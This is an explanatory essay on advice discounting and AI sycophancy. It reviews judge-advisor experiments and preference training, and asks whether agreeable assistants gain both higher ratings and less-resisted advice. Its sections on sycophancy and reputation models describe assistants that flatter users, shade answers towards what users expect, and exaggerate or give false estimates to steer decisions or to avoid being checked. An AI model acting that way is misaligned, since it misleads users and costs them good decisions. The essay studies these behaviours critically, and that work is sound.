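# Advice Discounting and Whether Agreeable AI Assistants Are Rewarded Twice

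## The question, the advice experiment and preference training

Advice discounting is people's tendency to move less towards advice than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, mostly by asking people to guess numbers such as distances and dates. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that by 2026 ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users, and that people were consulting such systems about money, work, health and the law. Developers train these assistants partly on people's judgements of their answers. An assistant may therefore gain twice by simply agreeing with users, who may rate answers that contradict them lower and also make less use of those answers than they should.

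Suppose a freelance web designer is about to quote a fixed price for a job. She thinks it will take 100 hours, but it will take 140 because she has forgotten testing and the client's revisions. She asks an AI assistant whether 100 hours sounds right. One assistant might agree and compliment her planning. Another might reply that the plan leaves out testing and revisions, and that 140 hours is a better estimate.

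The designer likes the agreeing reply and gives it a thumbs-up. She quotes for 100 hours and later works 40 more unpaid. If she gets the correction instead, it annoys her a little, so she rates it lower, but she doesn't dismiss it. She quotes for 114 hours and works 26 unpaid, 14 fewer than with the reply she preferred. These numbers are invented, and whether people behave like this is an empirical question, but the example shows two separate losses. The correction gets a lower rating because it disagrees with her, which is a *rating penalty*. The 26 hours she still works unpaid come from limited *uptake*, which is how far advice changes what a person finally believes, decides or does. When people lose a benefit because they underuse advice that disagrees with them, the loss is an *uptake penalty*.

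### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard way to measure uptake is the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person gives an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final estimate. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, traces the design to Sniezek and Buckley, who introduced it in 1995 to study the effect of advice separately from other parts of group decision-making. The "judge" has to give the answer, while the "advisor" only supplies an opinion, which in many studies the judge sees just as a number on a screen.

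Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a simple version of the advice experiment. Thirty undergraduates answered fifteen questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. For each, they typed a best estimate and a range they thought 95% likely to contain the truth. They then saw each question again, with their earlier answer beside that of an advisor identified only by a letter, and gave a final estimate. The computer drew the advice at random from 50 answers that other people had given. The students weren't told the right answers during the experiment, but they earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

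From the three numbers Yaniv computed the *weight of advice*, the share of the gap between first estimate and advice that the person closes:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The designer's first estimate was 100 hours, the advice was 140, and her final estimate was 114. Her weight of advice is therefore (114 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 14/40 = 0.35.

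The formula works the same way when the advice lies below the first estimate. In Yaniv's sample question, the student dates the canal to 1905 and the advisor says 1830. Yaniv's students gave advice an average weight of 0.27, which here would mean a final answer of about 1885. The canal opened in 1869. A student who averaged the two dates would have been off by less than two years, because one guess was too late and the other too early by nearly the same amount. Independent errors partly cancel, which is the statistical case for listening even to someone no better informed than oneself.

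It also supplies the benchmark for *egocentric discounting*, which means giving one's own opinion more weight than its accuracy relative to the advice justifies. If two guessers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each should give the other's advice a weight of one half. The justified weight is higher for an expert's advice and close to zero for a hopeless advisor's. The designer's 0.35 is therefore too low only if the assistant's record on such projects, compared with her own, justifies more.

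When the advisors are real people, researchers don't control *advice distance*, which is how far the advice lies from the first estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, controlled it by generating the advice themselves. In their first experiment, students estimated the air distance between two European capitals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw a supposed advisor's estimate, which was actually their own raised or lowered by 5% to 75%, and gave a final estimate and a new confidence rating. The procedure is easy to adapt to AI advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, used the same sequence in a forecasting game whose 69 participants received numbers labelled as coming from a human expert, a company's AI system or a personal AI assistant.

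The weight of advice can't measure the effect of full agreement, which is a problem for a study of agreeable assistants. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula's denominator is zero, so the weight is undefined and researchers have to leave the trial out. The reply that endorsed the designer's 100 hours therefore has no weight of advice, whatever it did to her income. The measure also captures near-agreement poorly. In the air-distance experiment, students whose advice was closest to their own estimate left that estimate unchanged about 80% of the time, which counts as ignoring the advice, yet their confidence rose. Outright agreement could plausibly also make people more confident without changing their estimate.

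Choices between options raise the opposite problem. Treffenstädt explains that researchers usually count the share of final decisions that match the advice, so a person who was going to pick A anyway and is advised to pick A counts as having followed the advice. An assistant that always agreed would score very well on this measure. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), a study of advice from a machine-learning model, avoided this problem by showing advice only when it contradicted the participant's first choice. In a pre-study with ten students, matching advice had changed nobody's decision.

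A smaller problem is that researchers often reset negative weights to zero, as the air-distance study did, which hides anyone who moves *away* from advice out of irritation. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, see several measurement problems in ratio formulas of this kind and propose regression weights instead. The formula also misses some of the benefit of advice because it measures only movement on the current question. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, found that advice on some questions improved people's *first* estimates on later ones. In one of their experiments, this learning accounted for roughly 83% of the accuracy people gained from advice, and movement towards the advice on the current question for only 17%. A designer who partly ignores a correction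 may therefore still start from a better guess next time.

The weight of advice is still useful for measuring how people treat advice that differs from their view. But comparing an agreeing assistant with a correcting one requires measuring the quality of the final decision. For a job that takes 140 hours, a quote of 114 hours is better than a quote of 100.

### Sycophancy and useful disagreement

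Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than accuracy or sound judgment supports. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) gives much the same definition. A hint from the user can be enough to trigger it. In an example from *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), a user asks about the evidence on intermittent fasting, and the assistant replies that the user is right and the evidence is encouraging.

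Researchers agree less about how to measure sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) cites studies that look for agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's conduct in a personal conflict, support for the user's existing politics, or failure to question how the user has framed a request. Its own experiments use active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning. Conlon and Schwardmann check, among other things, whether the assistant raises more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Only agreement with false claims requires a known right answer, so an assistant can score as sycophantic on the other measures even when the user is right.

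*Useful disagreement* is advice that departs from the user's view and would improve the user's decision if followed. Both conditions matter. Had the job needed 100 hours, the assistant that insisted on 140 would have been wrong and would have deserved its poor rating. With estimates, following advice can also mean moving only part of the way toward it. The advisor's 1830 was slightly further from the truth than the student's own 1905, and was useful only for averaging with the student's estimate.

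### How preference-based training works

Preference-based training adjusts a model towards responses that people prefer, or that a model of their choices rates highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, brought this method to production scale. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers start from a model already trained to imitate good answers written by people, then take three steps.

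First, an annotator sees a prompt with two candidate answers and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such feedback, in which the question is whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

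Second, a *reward model* learns from the comparisons. This is a model, usually a language model with a new output layer, that gives each response a numerical score. The standard assumption is that the chance of people preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training sets the scores so that these probabilities fit the choices people made. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the reply that endorses the designer's 100 hours to the reply that corrects it. The endorsing reply will then score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whatever the annotators' reasons for preferring it.

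Third, developers train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the mathematical optimum multiplies the starting odds of the agreeing reply over the correction by e^(0.41/τ). A weaker penalty therefore favours agreement more. With equal starting odds and τ set at 0.1, agreement ends up ahead by about 58 to 1. This is not a forecast, because real training runs may not reach the optimum and the scores reflect many qualities besides agreement. But training can turn a 60–40 split among annotators into a more lopsided split in the assistant's behaviour.

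Developers also use variants of preference training. Direct preference optimization trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so any preference for agreement in them can still pass to the assistant. Constitutional AI replaces many of the human comparisons with the model's own critiques of its answers against written principles, so the assistant's tendency to agree depends a lot on what those principles say about disagreeing with users.

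In the standard procedure, the annotator is often not the user, and may have no web project and no pride in the figure of 100 hours. A rating penalty can arise here only if annotators favour replies that agree with somebody else's stated view. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* cites evidence that they tend to, and treats training on users' own reactions as a separate explanation of sycophancy.

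### Three claims in one hypothesis

The idea that agreeable assistants gain twice combines three claims, and each could fail while the others held:

1. Raters mark useful disagreement down.
2. Users underuse it.
3. Both losses reach the training signal.

A test of the claim about raters would compare ratings of agreeing and disagreeing replies that are otherwise alike, on questions where the disagreeing reply is known to be correct. Such replies are hard to match. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports less favourable ratings for an assistant designed to be objective, but does not show whether users minded the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it.

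Testing whether people underuse advice requires their initial view, their final decision and some standard for how much weight the advice deserved. User ratings cannot replace any of these, though one study can collect ratings as well. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants say which way they are leaning on a decision, chat with an AI system or do not, and then make the final decision. Those who chatted also report how useful and enjoyable they found the chat, and whether they would want the same chatbot again.

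Whether both losses reach training depends on what developers record. In ordinary rating-based training, the record of a comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a choice. It has no entry for the price the designer went on to quote. Had she trusted the correction completely and quoted for 140 hours, her rating could have been just the same, and so could its effect on the assistant. The rating penalty enters training by this route and the uptake penalty does not. (A rating that she gave months later, after counting her unpaid hours, would be a partial exception.)

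Uptake affects training when developers reward what users do, and the effect depends on which behaviour they reward. If they reward replies in proportion to how closely users act on them, the agreeing reply gets the full reward, since the designer quotes exactly the figure it endorsed, while the correction gets 0.35. The correction also gets a lower rating from her, so it is penalised twice, as the hypothesis predicts. If developers instead reward improvement in the decision, the agreeing reply gets nothing, because the quote stays at 100 hours, and the correction gets credit for 14 hours. Her discounting cuts that credit from a possible 40, but the correction still scores higher than the agreeing reply. Whether developers use either scheme or plain ratings, she still works 26 unpaid hours after hearing the correction, all of which it could have spared her.

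## Experiments on advice between people

Psychologists have measured how much people lose by only partly following good advice from other people, and whether they lose more when the advice is further from their own view.

### How much people discount advice

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how people weight advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. In the first study, participants saw the correct answer after each final estimate, so they could track the advisor's accuracy as well as their own. They noticed the difference between good and poor advisors but discounted advice from both. They also formed opinions of an advisor quickly, and Yaniv and Kleinberger concluded that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

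Yaniv's 2004 experiment on historical dates left out this feedback and gave similar results. The advisors were other students, and their guesses were slightly more accurate, with an average error of about 50 years compared with 56 for the participants. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the weight on the advice that would have made each participant's answer to each question most accurate. That weight averaged 0.44, compared with the 0.27 that participants actually gave.

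Giving the advice too little weight reduced their accuracy surprisingly little. Advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45. If everyone had given it 0.17 more weight on every question, the error would have fallen by only another 3% to 6%, a difference that could have been chance in a sample of thirty.

Discounting a peer's advice loses little accuracy. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving the advice a weight of w multiplies the average squared error by (1 − w)² + w². A weight of 0.5 halves the error, and a weight of 0.27 reduces it to 0.61 of its original size, which is nearly four fifths of the possible improvement. Discounting loses more when the adviser is right. The web designer who quotes 100 hours for a 140-hour job underquotes by four hours for every tenth of weight she withholds from the correction. Useful disagreement from a well-informed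 assistant is closer to her case than to that of two students guessing dates.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their initial estimate to the advice. They moved 32% when the experimenters' description suggested a poor advisor, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a good one. Age, gender and cultural individualism made no detectable difference, although very few of the studies included children or older adults.

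One half is the right weight only for advice from an equal, so people who give experts 48% may be discounting them about as heavily as they discount strangers. Participants barely distinguished a poor advisor from one they knew nothing about. Bailey and colleagues treat the two weights, 32% and 37%, as equivalent in their discussion, though their combined model finds a small difference.

The true averages are probably somewhat lower. Studies that found low weights seem to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this lowers the three figures to 29%, 36% and 41%. Researchers also tend to reset negative weights to zero, which raises the average. The accuracy of the advice could be coded for only about a third of the effects, so the figures are better evidence of how far people move than of how far they should have moved.

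Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tackled that second problem directly. Their 89 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, judged its direction and said how confident they were. They then saw an adviser's judgement and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction. The advisers were openly artificial agents, which the researchers built from each participant's own record. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and one 20 points less accurate, while others differed only in how confident they were or how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. Nobody had an advisor's feelings to consider, so the design isolates the reasoning side of advice. (Whether people treat advice from real AI systems differently is a separate matter.)

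For each trial, a Bayesian model calculated the best final answer given the information the participant had at that point. Participants gave the advice an average weight of about 0.35, although the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. Advice still raised the share of accurate answers from 42% to 51% in the first experiment and from 43% to 53% in the second. Zonca and colleagues estimated that participants missed accuracy gains of 13% on average, ranging from 2% to 28%. The shortfall was largest with the most accurate adviser. In the first experiment, participants' final accuracy was 12 percentage points below the model's when the adviser was more accurate than they were, and one point below when the adviser was less accurate.

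The study also rules out several explanations for advice discounting, including that people don't know how good the adviser is. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and the adviser's before each block of trials, along with figures on both parties' confidence, but overall participants' weighting came no closer to the model's. Participants also didn't rely on a single cue or apply one fixed rule to every adviser. They sensibly gave more weight to accurate advisers and confident answers, but they adjusted too little.

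The remaining explanation is that people have and use the relevant information but combine it poorly. Participants started with too much weight on their own judgement and then under-reacted to what they knew about the adviser. They also used the adviser's confidence far less than the model did, but used their own almost as much. The authors acknowledge that their model ignores the mental effort of weighing this information, so some of the shortfall may be a reasonable way to save effort.

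### Near advice, far advice and the shape of the curve

Yaniv expected people to give less weight to distant advice because persuasion researchers had found a similar effect. In a 1966 experiment by Bochner and Insko, a message recommended between zero and eight hours of sleep a night. As the recommendation became more extreme, people moved a smaller fraction of the way toward it.

Yaniv tested the idea with dates in two further studies. In the first, 48 people answered 24 questions, and the computer ranked 120 earlier answers to each question by their distance from the participant's own. It then showed one that was near, intermediate or far, on average 24, 50 or 94 years away. In the second, with 76 people, the computer shifted the participant's own estimate by 15 to 20, 40 to 45 or 70 to 75 years and presented the result as advice. Yaniv divided each group in half by the accuracy of their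 first estimates.

| Average weight of advice | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected answers, more accurate half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Selected answers, less accurate half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Shifted estimates, more accurate half | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Shifted estimates, less accurate half | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The more accurate participants gave less weight to advice that was far from their own estimates in both studies. The less accurate ones did so only when the computer made up the advice, so the pattern may not hold generally.

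Yaniv also used the shifted estimates to compare advice that pointed towards the truth with advice that pointed away from it. People gave helpful advice more weight even though nobody told them which was which, presumably because they could remember something that supported it. Among the more accurate half, the weight of helpful advice fell from 0.33 when it was near to 0.27 when it was far, while the weight of misleading advice fell from 0.29 to 0.18. The less accurate half did not favour helpful advice when it was far, giving it a weight of 0.29, compared with 0.34 for misleading advice. That pattern was unstable, but if it holds, people with more to gain from a large correction are worse at recognising one.

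Schultze and colleagues doubted that the decline was steady, because three bands of distance are too few to show the shape of a curve, and even Yaniv's "near" advice was 15 years or more away. They ran six experiments with 344 people in total, starting with the air-distance study. Most varied how far the advice was from the person's own estimate in steps of 5%, some of them up to 150% of that estimate. Some asked about the calories in foods or historical dates instead of air distances.

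In all six experiments, people gave little weight to advice very close to their own estimate. The weight rose steeply with distance, peaked at about 64% away when the experiments were pooled, and then fell gradually. The coefficients of the pooled curve imply a weight of roughly 0.15 for advice 5% away, 0.32 at the peak and 0.27 at 150%. Differences in method don't seem to explain the disagreement with Yaniv, because the fifth experiment copied his type of question, his changing anonymous advisors and his style of bonus, and people still gave little weight to near advice.

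The evidence for the rise in this curve is stronger than the evidence for the fall. When the researchers split the data at the peak, the rise was clear in every experiment, but the fall was statistically significant in only three of the six and not in the pooled data. The low weight people give to very near advice is therefore well established, while the extra discounting of distant advice is modest and sometimes undetectable. Distant advice may be discounted more when people have several opinions to choose from. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) showed participants two, four or eight opinions at once and found that participants heavily discounted the ones far from their own.

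Near advice gets a low average weight mainly because people leave their estimate alone. In the first air-distance experiment, where about 80% did so after the nearest advice, the share fell quickly and levelled off once advice was about 20% away. In the other experiments it settled at between roughly 20% and 40%, depending on the task and the advisor. Ignoring a suggestion of 105 when one's own answer is 100 rarely costs much, since at most there are five units to gain. (Schultze and colleagues point out that drug doses would be an exception.)

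The amount people moved, by contrast, kept rising with distance in all six experiments. One theory of persuasion predicts that movement peaks at moderate distances and then shrinks as people dismiss extreme messages, but the researchers found no such reversal, even at 150%. In the sixth experiment the increases got smaller with distance, so a reversal beyond the tested range remains possible.

Yaniv's averages show the same pattern, although he reported them as evidence that more distant advice has less influence. For the more accurate half of participants in his last study, multiplying the weight they gave advice by its distance from their first estimate gives movements of roughly 5, 12 and 17 years for near, intermediate and far advice.

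### Why near advice makes people more confident

In the first experiment by Schultze and colleagues, people's confidence rose by about 0.9 of a point on the seven-point scale, according to the fitted curve, when the advice was 5% away from their own estimate. The gain shrank with distance and became indistinguishable from zero at around 35% to 40%. People gained more confidence from an advisor presented as competent. In one experiment, an advisor described as ranking 78th out of 100 produced only small gains at any distance.

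Two people who independently reach nearly the same answer each have reason to be more confident. In these experiments, however, the computer produced the advice by altering the participant's own number, so its closeness to that number was not evidence of accuracy. Participants couldn't have known this, and they became more confident.

Real opinions can mislead in the same way if someone has selected them for similarity. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, compared opinions drawn at random with opinions chosen because they were close to the participant's own. They argue that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict and put some trust in agreement that comes only from the selection. As a result, people can end up more confident in their less accurate judgements.

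A sycophantic assistant resembles the computer in these experiments because its answer is partly based on what the user has just told it. If it endorses the designer's estimate of 100 hours, she may feel sure enough to offer a fixed price with no allowance for overruns. None of the six experiments used advice identical to the participant's estimate, so this is a small extrapolation from their results. But it suggests that agreement has a benefit over correction that isn't captured by measuring how far people move their estimates.

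### What the averages hide

Few people move about a third of the way toward the advice each time, even though the average weight is 0.35. In Yaniv's first study, 58% of the answers had a weight between 0 and 0.3, and 22% had one between 0.7 and 1. Only 20% fell in the middle, where answers that split the difference would be.

In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) reanalysed three datasets and found that responses to advice fell into three clusters in each. People ignored the advice, adopted it completely or settled somewhere in between. They model this as two steps, in which people first decide quickly whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and those who compromise then judge, with more effort, how far to move. When they applied the model to the air-distance data, the first step accounted for the low weight people gave to advice close to their own estimates,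 and the second accounted for their more general tendency to favour those estimates.

*Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) describes two basic strategies people use, averaging the two estimates or choosing one of them. But having one's own opinion seems to discourage averaging. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011), participants revising their own estimates often ignored advice, while those combining other people's estimates averaged them. Both groups had received identical feedback about past accuracy.

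The mixture matters because the average weight can be ideal even when nobody benefits from the advice. In the Suez Canal example, if half of a group keep the student's 1905 and half switch to the advisor's 1830, their average weight is 0.5, the ideal for two equals, but they miss the true date by 37.5 years on average. If they all choose the midpoint, the average weight is still 0.5, but they miss by only 1.5 years.

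When the advice is correct, the mixture of responses affects who bears the loss but not the average loss. An average weight of 0.35 could mean that a hundred designers all quote 114 hours, or that 65 of them quote 100 and 35 quote 140. They work an average of 26 unpaid hours either way. In the second case, however, the 65 who quote 100 get nothing from the correction, and a better argument for raising their quotes a little would not help them because they had already decided not to change them.

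### A worked example

Suppose the designer's first estimate is again 100 hours and she receives one of three pieces of advice. The weights below are illustrative, chosen to fall more steeply with distance than they did in most of the experiments.

| Advice | Weight | She moves by | Final estimate | Gap still left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 hours | 0.50 | 5 hours | 105 hours | 5 hours |
| 140 hours | 0.35 | 14 hours | 114 hours | 26 hours |
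| 180 hours | 0.25 | 20 hours | 120 hours | 60 hours |

The most distant advice moves her across half as large a share of the gap as the nearest advice does, but four times as many hours. Disagreeing more therefore reduces the proportional response to advice without reducing the absolute movement. More distant advice would still move her further if the weight she gave it did not decline steadily with distance. Under the pooled curve from Schultze and colleagues, the weights would be roughly 0.22, 0.31 and 0.32, and she would move by about 2, 12 and 25 hours.

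If the job will really take 180 hours and the assistant tells her so, her quote will be 60 hours short. If the assistant softens its answer to 110 hours to stay close to her view, she will give the advice more weight, but her quote will be 75 hours short. Discounting reduces the benefit of a large, correct disagreement, but in this example a smaller disagreement is never the better choice.

However, exaggerated advice can bring her estimate closer to the truth than honest advice. If the job will take 140 hours, an honest answer of 140 moves her estimate to 114, while a false answer of 180 moves it to 120. Training that rewarded only the accuracy of her next estimate could therefore favour the false answer. The benefit would be fragile if Yaniv and Kleinberger are right that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

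### From numbers on a screen to conversations

In most of these experiments, people received advice as numbers. Participants interacted with their advisors by computer in 111 of the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, in writing in another 12, and face to face in only two. The stakes were also small. Yaniv paid a bonus of one shekel per answer, about 30 US cents at the time. In several of the air-distance and calorie experiments, the five most accurate participants won cinema vouchers.

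It is hard to attribute this discounting to wounded pride or public embarrassment, because participants typed their answers in private and had little reason to care about the distance between two capitals. A designer who has already told a client "100 hours" has more reason to defend her estimate, so she might discount a correction more heavily than the students did. The experiments don't measure how much more.

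In conversation, the assistant can also explain its number. It can tell her that she has left out testing and revisions, which she can check against her own plan. Schultze and colleagues suggest that when advisors can explain themselves, the plausibility of the explanation may matter more than how far the advice is from the person's own estimate. If so, a well-argued 180 could shift her estimate more than an unexplained 140, and a weight measured with bare numbers would understate the effect of a well-explained correction.

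The experiments also required people to commit to an answer before they saw advice, whereas someone using an assistant may ask before having a view. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had participants use other people's opinions to estimate the calories in foods. Participants who had to suspend their own judgement used the opinions in a less self-centred way and gave more accurate estimates than those who could form their own opinion first. The measured size of egocentric discounting therefore applies best to users who already have an opinion, although these are also the users a sycophantic assistant can agree with.

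The type of question also affects how much people use advice. Bailey and colleagues found that participants who knew nothing about the advisor's quality moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer, and 55% on subjective or uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts and ratings of services. Many requests to an AI assistant are subjective or uncertain. People may be more open to advice on these requests, but it is also harder to judge how much weight the advice deserved when there is no correct answer.

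There is less evidence from serious conversations. Yaniv cites a 1989 review of genetic counselling in which Kessler concluded that counselling rarely changes reproductive decisions dramatically and that people's prior intentions best predict their decisions. This looks like discounting when the stakes are very high, but it could also be entirely reasonable, because a decision to have a child depends on values that a counsellor's figures don't settle.

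Almost none of this work bears on ratings. Yaniv and Kleinberger's study comes closest because it measured how people valued an advisor, by what they would pay for advice. Schultze and colleagues recorded how much participants changed their estimates and how confident they were, but not what they thought of the advice. They recommended asking participants in later studies how plausible and how good they find it.

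## Why disagreement can lower both trust and uptake

The designer who gives a correction a low rating and only partly follows it may be doing both for the same reason. She can't check in advance whether the job will take 140 hours, so she judges the assistant partly by whether its answer sounds right to her. If the correction makes her think the assistant is unreliable, she will rate it lower and give its advice less weight. But the low rating and the partial uptake could also have separate causes. She might rate the correction low because it annoys her, and adjust her estimate too little because she is attached to her first number. Anything that helped her judge the assistant better would reduce both effects if they share a cause, but separate causes would need separate remedies.

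### Agreement as evidence of quality

Suppose the question is just whether 100 hours will be enough, and the designer is 90% sure it will be. As far as she knows, the assistant is equally likely to be good (right on 90% of such questions) or useless (right on 50%). Its errors are independent of hers.

A good assistant agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong, and the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A useless one agrees half the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the assistant is good after each reply:

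after agreement: 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.50) = 62%

after disagreement: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50) = 26%

One contradiction has roughly halved her estimate of the assistant's quality, although she has learned nothing yet about how long the job will take. If her ratings reflect how good she thinks the assistant is, she will rate the correction lower.

Her confidence in her own answer falls much less. Averaged over the two types, the assistant is right 70% of the time. The chance that she is right and it is wrong is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the chance that she is wrong and it is right is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. So after a disagreement she is 0.27/0.34, or 79%, sure of her answer, and she keeps it.

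If she is right 90% of the time when she feels this sure, she is correct to keep her answer. Over 100 such questions, the assistant will contradict her 34 times and be wrong in 27 of them. She will think less of it after all 34, including the seven in which it was right. Its ratings can therefore fall without any mistake in how she weighs its advice.

Now suppose she feels 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time. The table compares what she concludes with what she should conclude.

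| | Starting from 90% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is good, after agreement | 62% | 54% |
| Assistant is good, after disagreement | 26% | 46% |
| Her answer is right, after agreement | 95% | 78% |
| Her answer is right, after disagreement | 79% | 39% |

After a disagreement, her answer has only a 39% chance of being right, so she should have switched. Over 100 questions, she would get 70 right by switching whenever the assistant disagreed, but she gets 60 by never switching. The arithmetic is the same in both columns, so the loss comes from her overconfidence, not from treating disagreement as evidence against the assistant. Her overconfidence also makes the rating penalty larger. If she had known how often she was wrong, a contradiction would have lowered her estimate of the assistant's quality only slightly, from 50% to 46%.

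All of this assumes that the assistant's errors are independent of the user's, which is not true of a sycophantic assistant. If the assistant endorses five answers in a row that the user is 90% sure of, and she treats each endorsement as an independent opinion, her estimate of the probability that the assistant is good rises to 92%. If she knows that it endorses everything, she learns nothing from its agreement. Users seem to have some idea of this, since Conlon and Schwardmann find that people, on average, allow for an assistant's sycophancy.

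### Why a source might choose to agree

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models news outlets whose customers can't observe their quality directly. A rational customer takes a report that fits her expectations as a sign of a better outlet, for the same reason that the designer does. Outlets therefore slant their reports towards what their customers already believe, even though this can leave everyone worse off. The slant is weaker when customers get independent evidence about what really happened. According to *Spin Cycle*, a Chicago Booth article about this research, an outlet worried about its reputation may hold back a story that contradicts its customers' beliefs even when it believes the story.

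Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, found a similar incentive inside firms. In the basic model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss needs an estimate of some quantity and wants an employee to work hard at producing one. She can compare his estimate only with her own rougher one, and if nobody will ever learn more, she can only reward him for coming close to hers. If he can guess her figure, he has a reason to shade his report towards it. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether, because the pay that makes people work also makes them less honest. An annotator who can't verify an answer and compares it with her own opinion is in much the same position as the boss.

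The customer and the boss in these two models want accuracy and don't enjoy being agreed with. They reward agreement because they have no better way to judge accuracy.

The argument is less secure for numerical estimates. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* considers a company that wants its model to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. A highly reliable source relies less on what people already expect, so its estimates are more spread out. A weaker model can imitate this by exaggerating how far its estimates are from what people expect. In the paper's example, the user expects 100 hours and the model's honest estimate is 120. The best number to report would be about 136 if nobody checked the model's answers, about 124 if users checked a quarter of them, and 121 if they checked every one.

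Sycophancy returns if users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. Checks tend to expose the weaker model, because its answers are usually further from the truth, so it gains by giving answers that users won't check. In the same illustration, when the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer towards a quarter for a surprising one, the best policy shifts about 85% of the model's estimates towards the user's view. The paper assumes this pattern of checking, so the result depends on whether users behave that way. It does mean that a correction such as "140 hours" need not damage an assistant's reputation the way a flat "no" would.

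### Learning whom to trust

The most direct evidence that people judge advisors this way comes from *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020). Participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which held more. They said how sure they were, heard the opinion of one of several virtual advisors, and answered again. Half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers. The researchers measured trust by having participants rate each advisor every second block, and by recording each advisor's *influence*, meaning how far participants' confidence shifted towards the advice.

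Agreement is a reasonable guide to an advisor's accuracy when opinions are independent. The researchers adjusted the difficulty of the questions so that participants were right about 70% of the time. An independent advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree with them on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. This small gap is informative over hundreds of questions. In the first experiment, with 46 people and independent advisors, participants rated the more accurate advisors higher and followed them more, and feedback made no reliable difference.

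The second experiment, also with 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. Participants could expect to get three in every ten questions wrong. One advisor was 80% accurate but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, and contradicted two and a half of those three mistakes on average. Another was 60% accurate but agreed 80% of the time, and endorsed two and a half of them on average. Without feedback, participants rated advisors by how often each one agreed with them, and accuracy made no detectable difference, so the advisor who endorsed more of their mistakes got higher ratings.

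Advisors who usually agreed with participants also had more influence, even on questions where they happened to disagree. Participants had therefore learned something about the advisor and weren't merely rejecting individual answers they didn't like. But even without feedback, influence also depended somewhat on the advisor's accuracy, while participants' ratings did not reflect this difference. This was the only systematic divergence Pescetelli and Yeung found between the two measures. They suggest that participants relied on agreement when rating advisors because it was the easiest thing to remember.

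They think people give agreement more weight when they are more confident in their own answer, so an advisor gains most by agreeing with answers people are already sure of. Their third experiment tested this with three advisors who were equally accurate and agreed equally often overall. When participants got no feedback, the advisor who tended to agree when they were already confident got the highest ratings and had the most influence, although its lead over one of the other two was not reliable.

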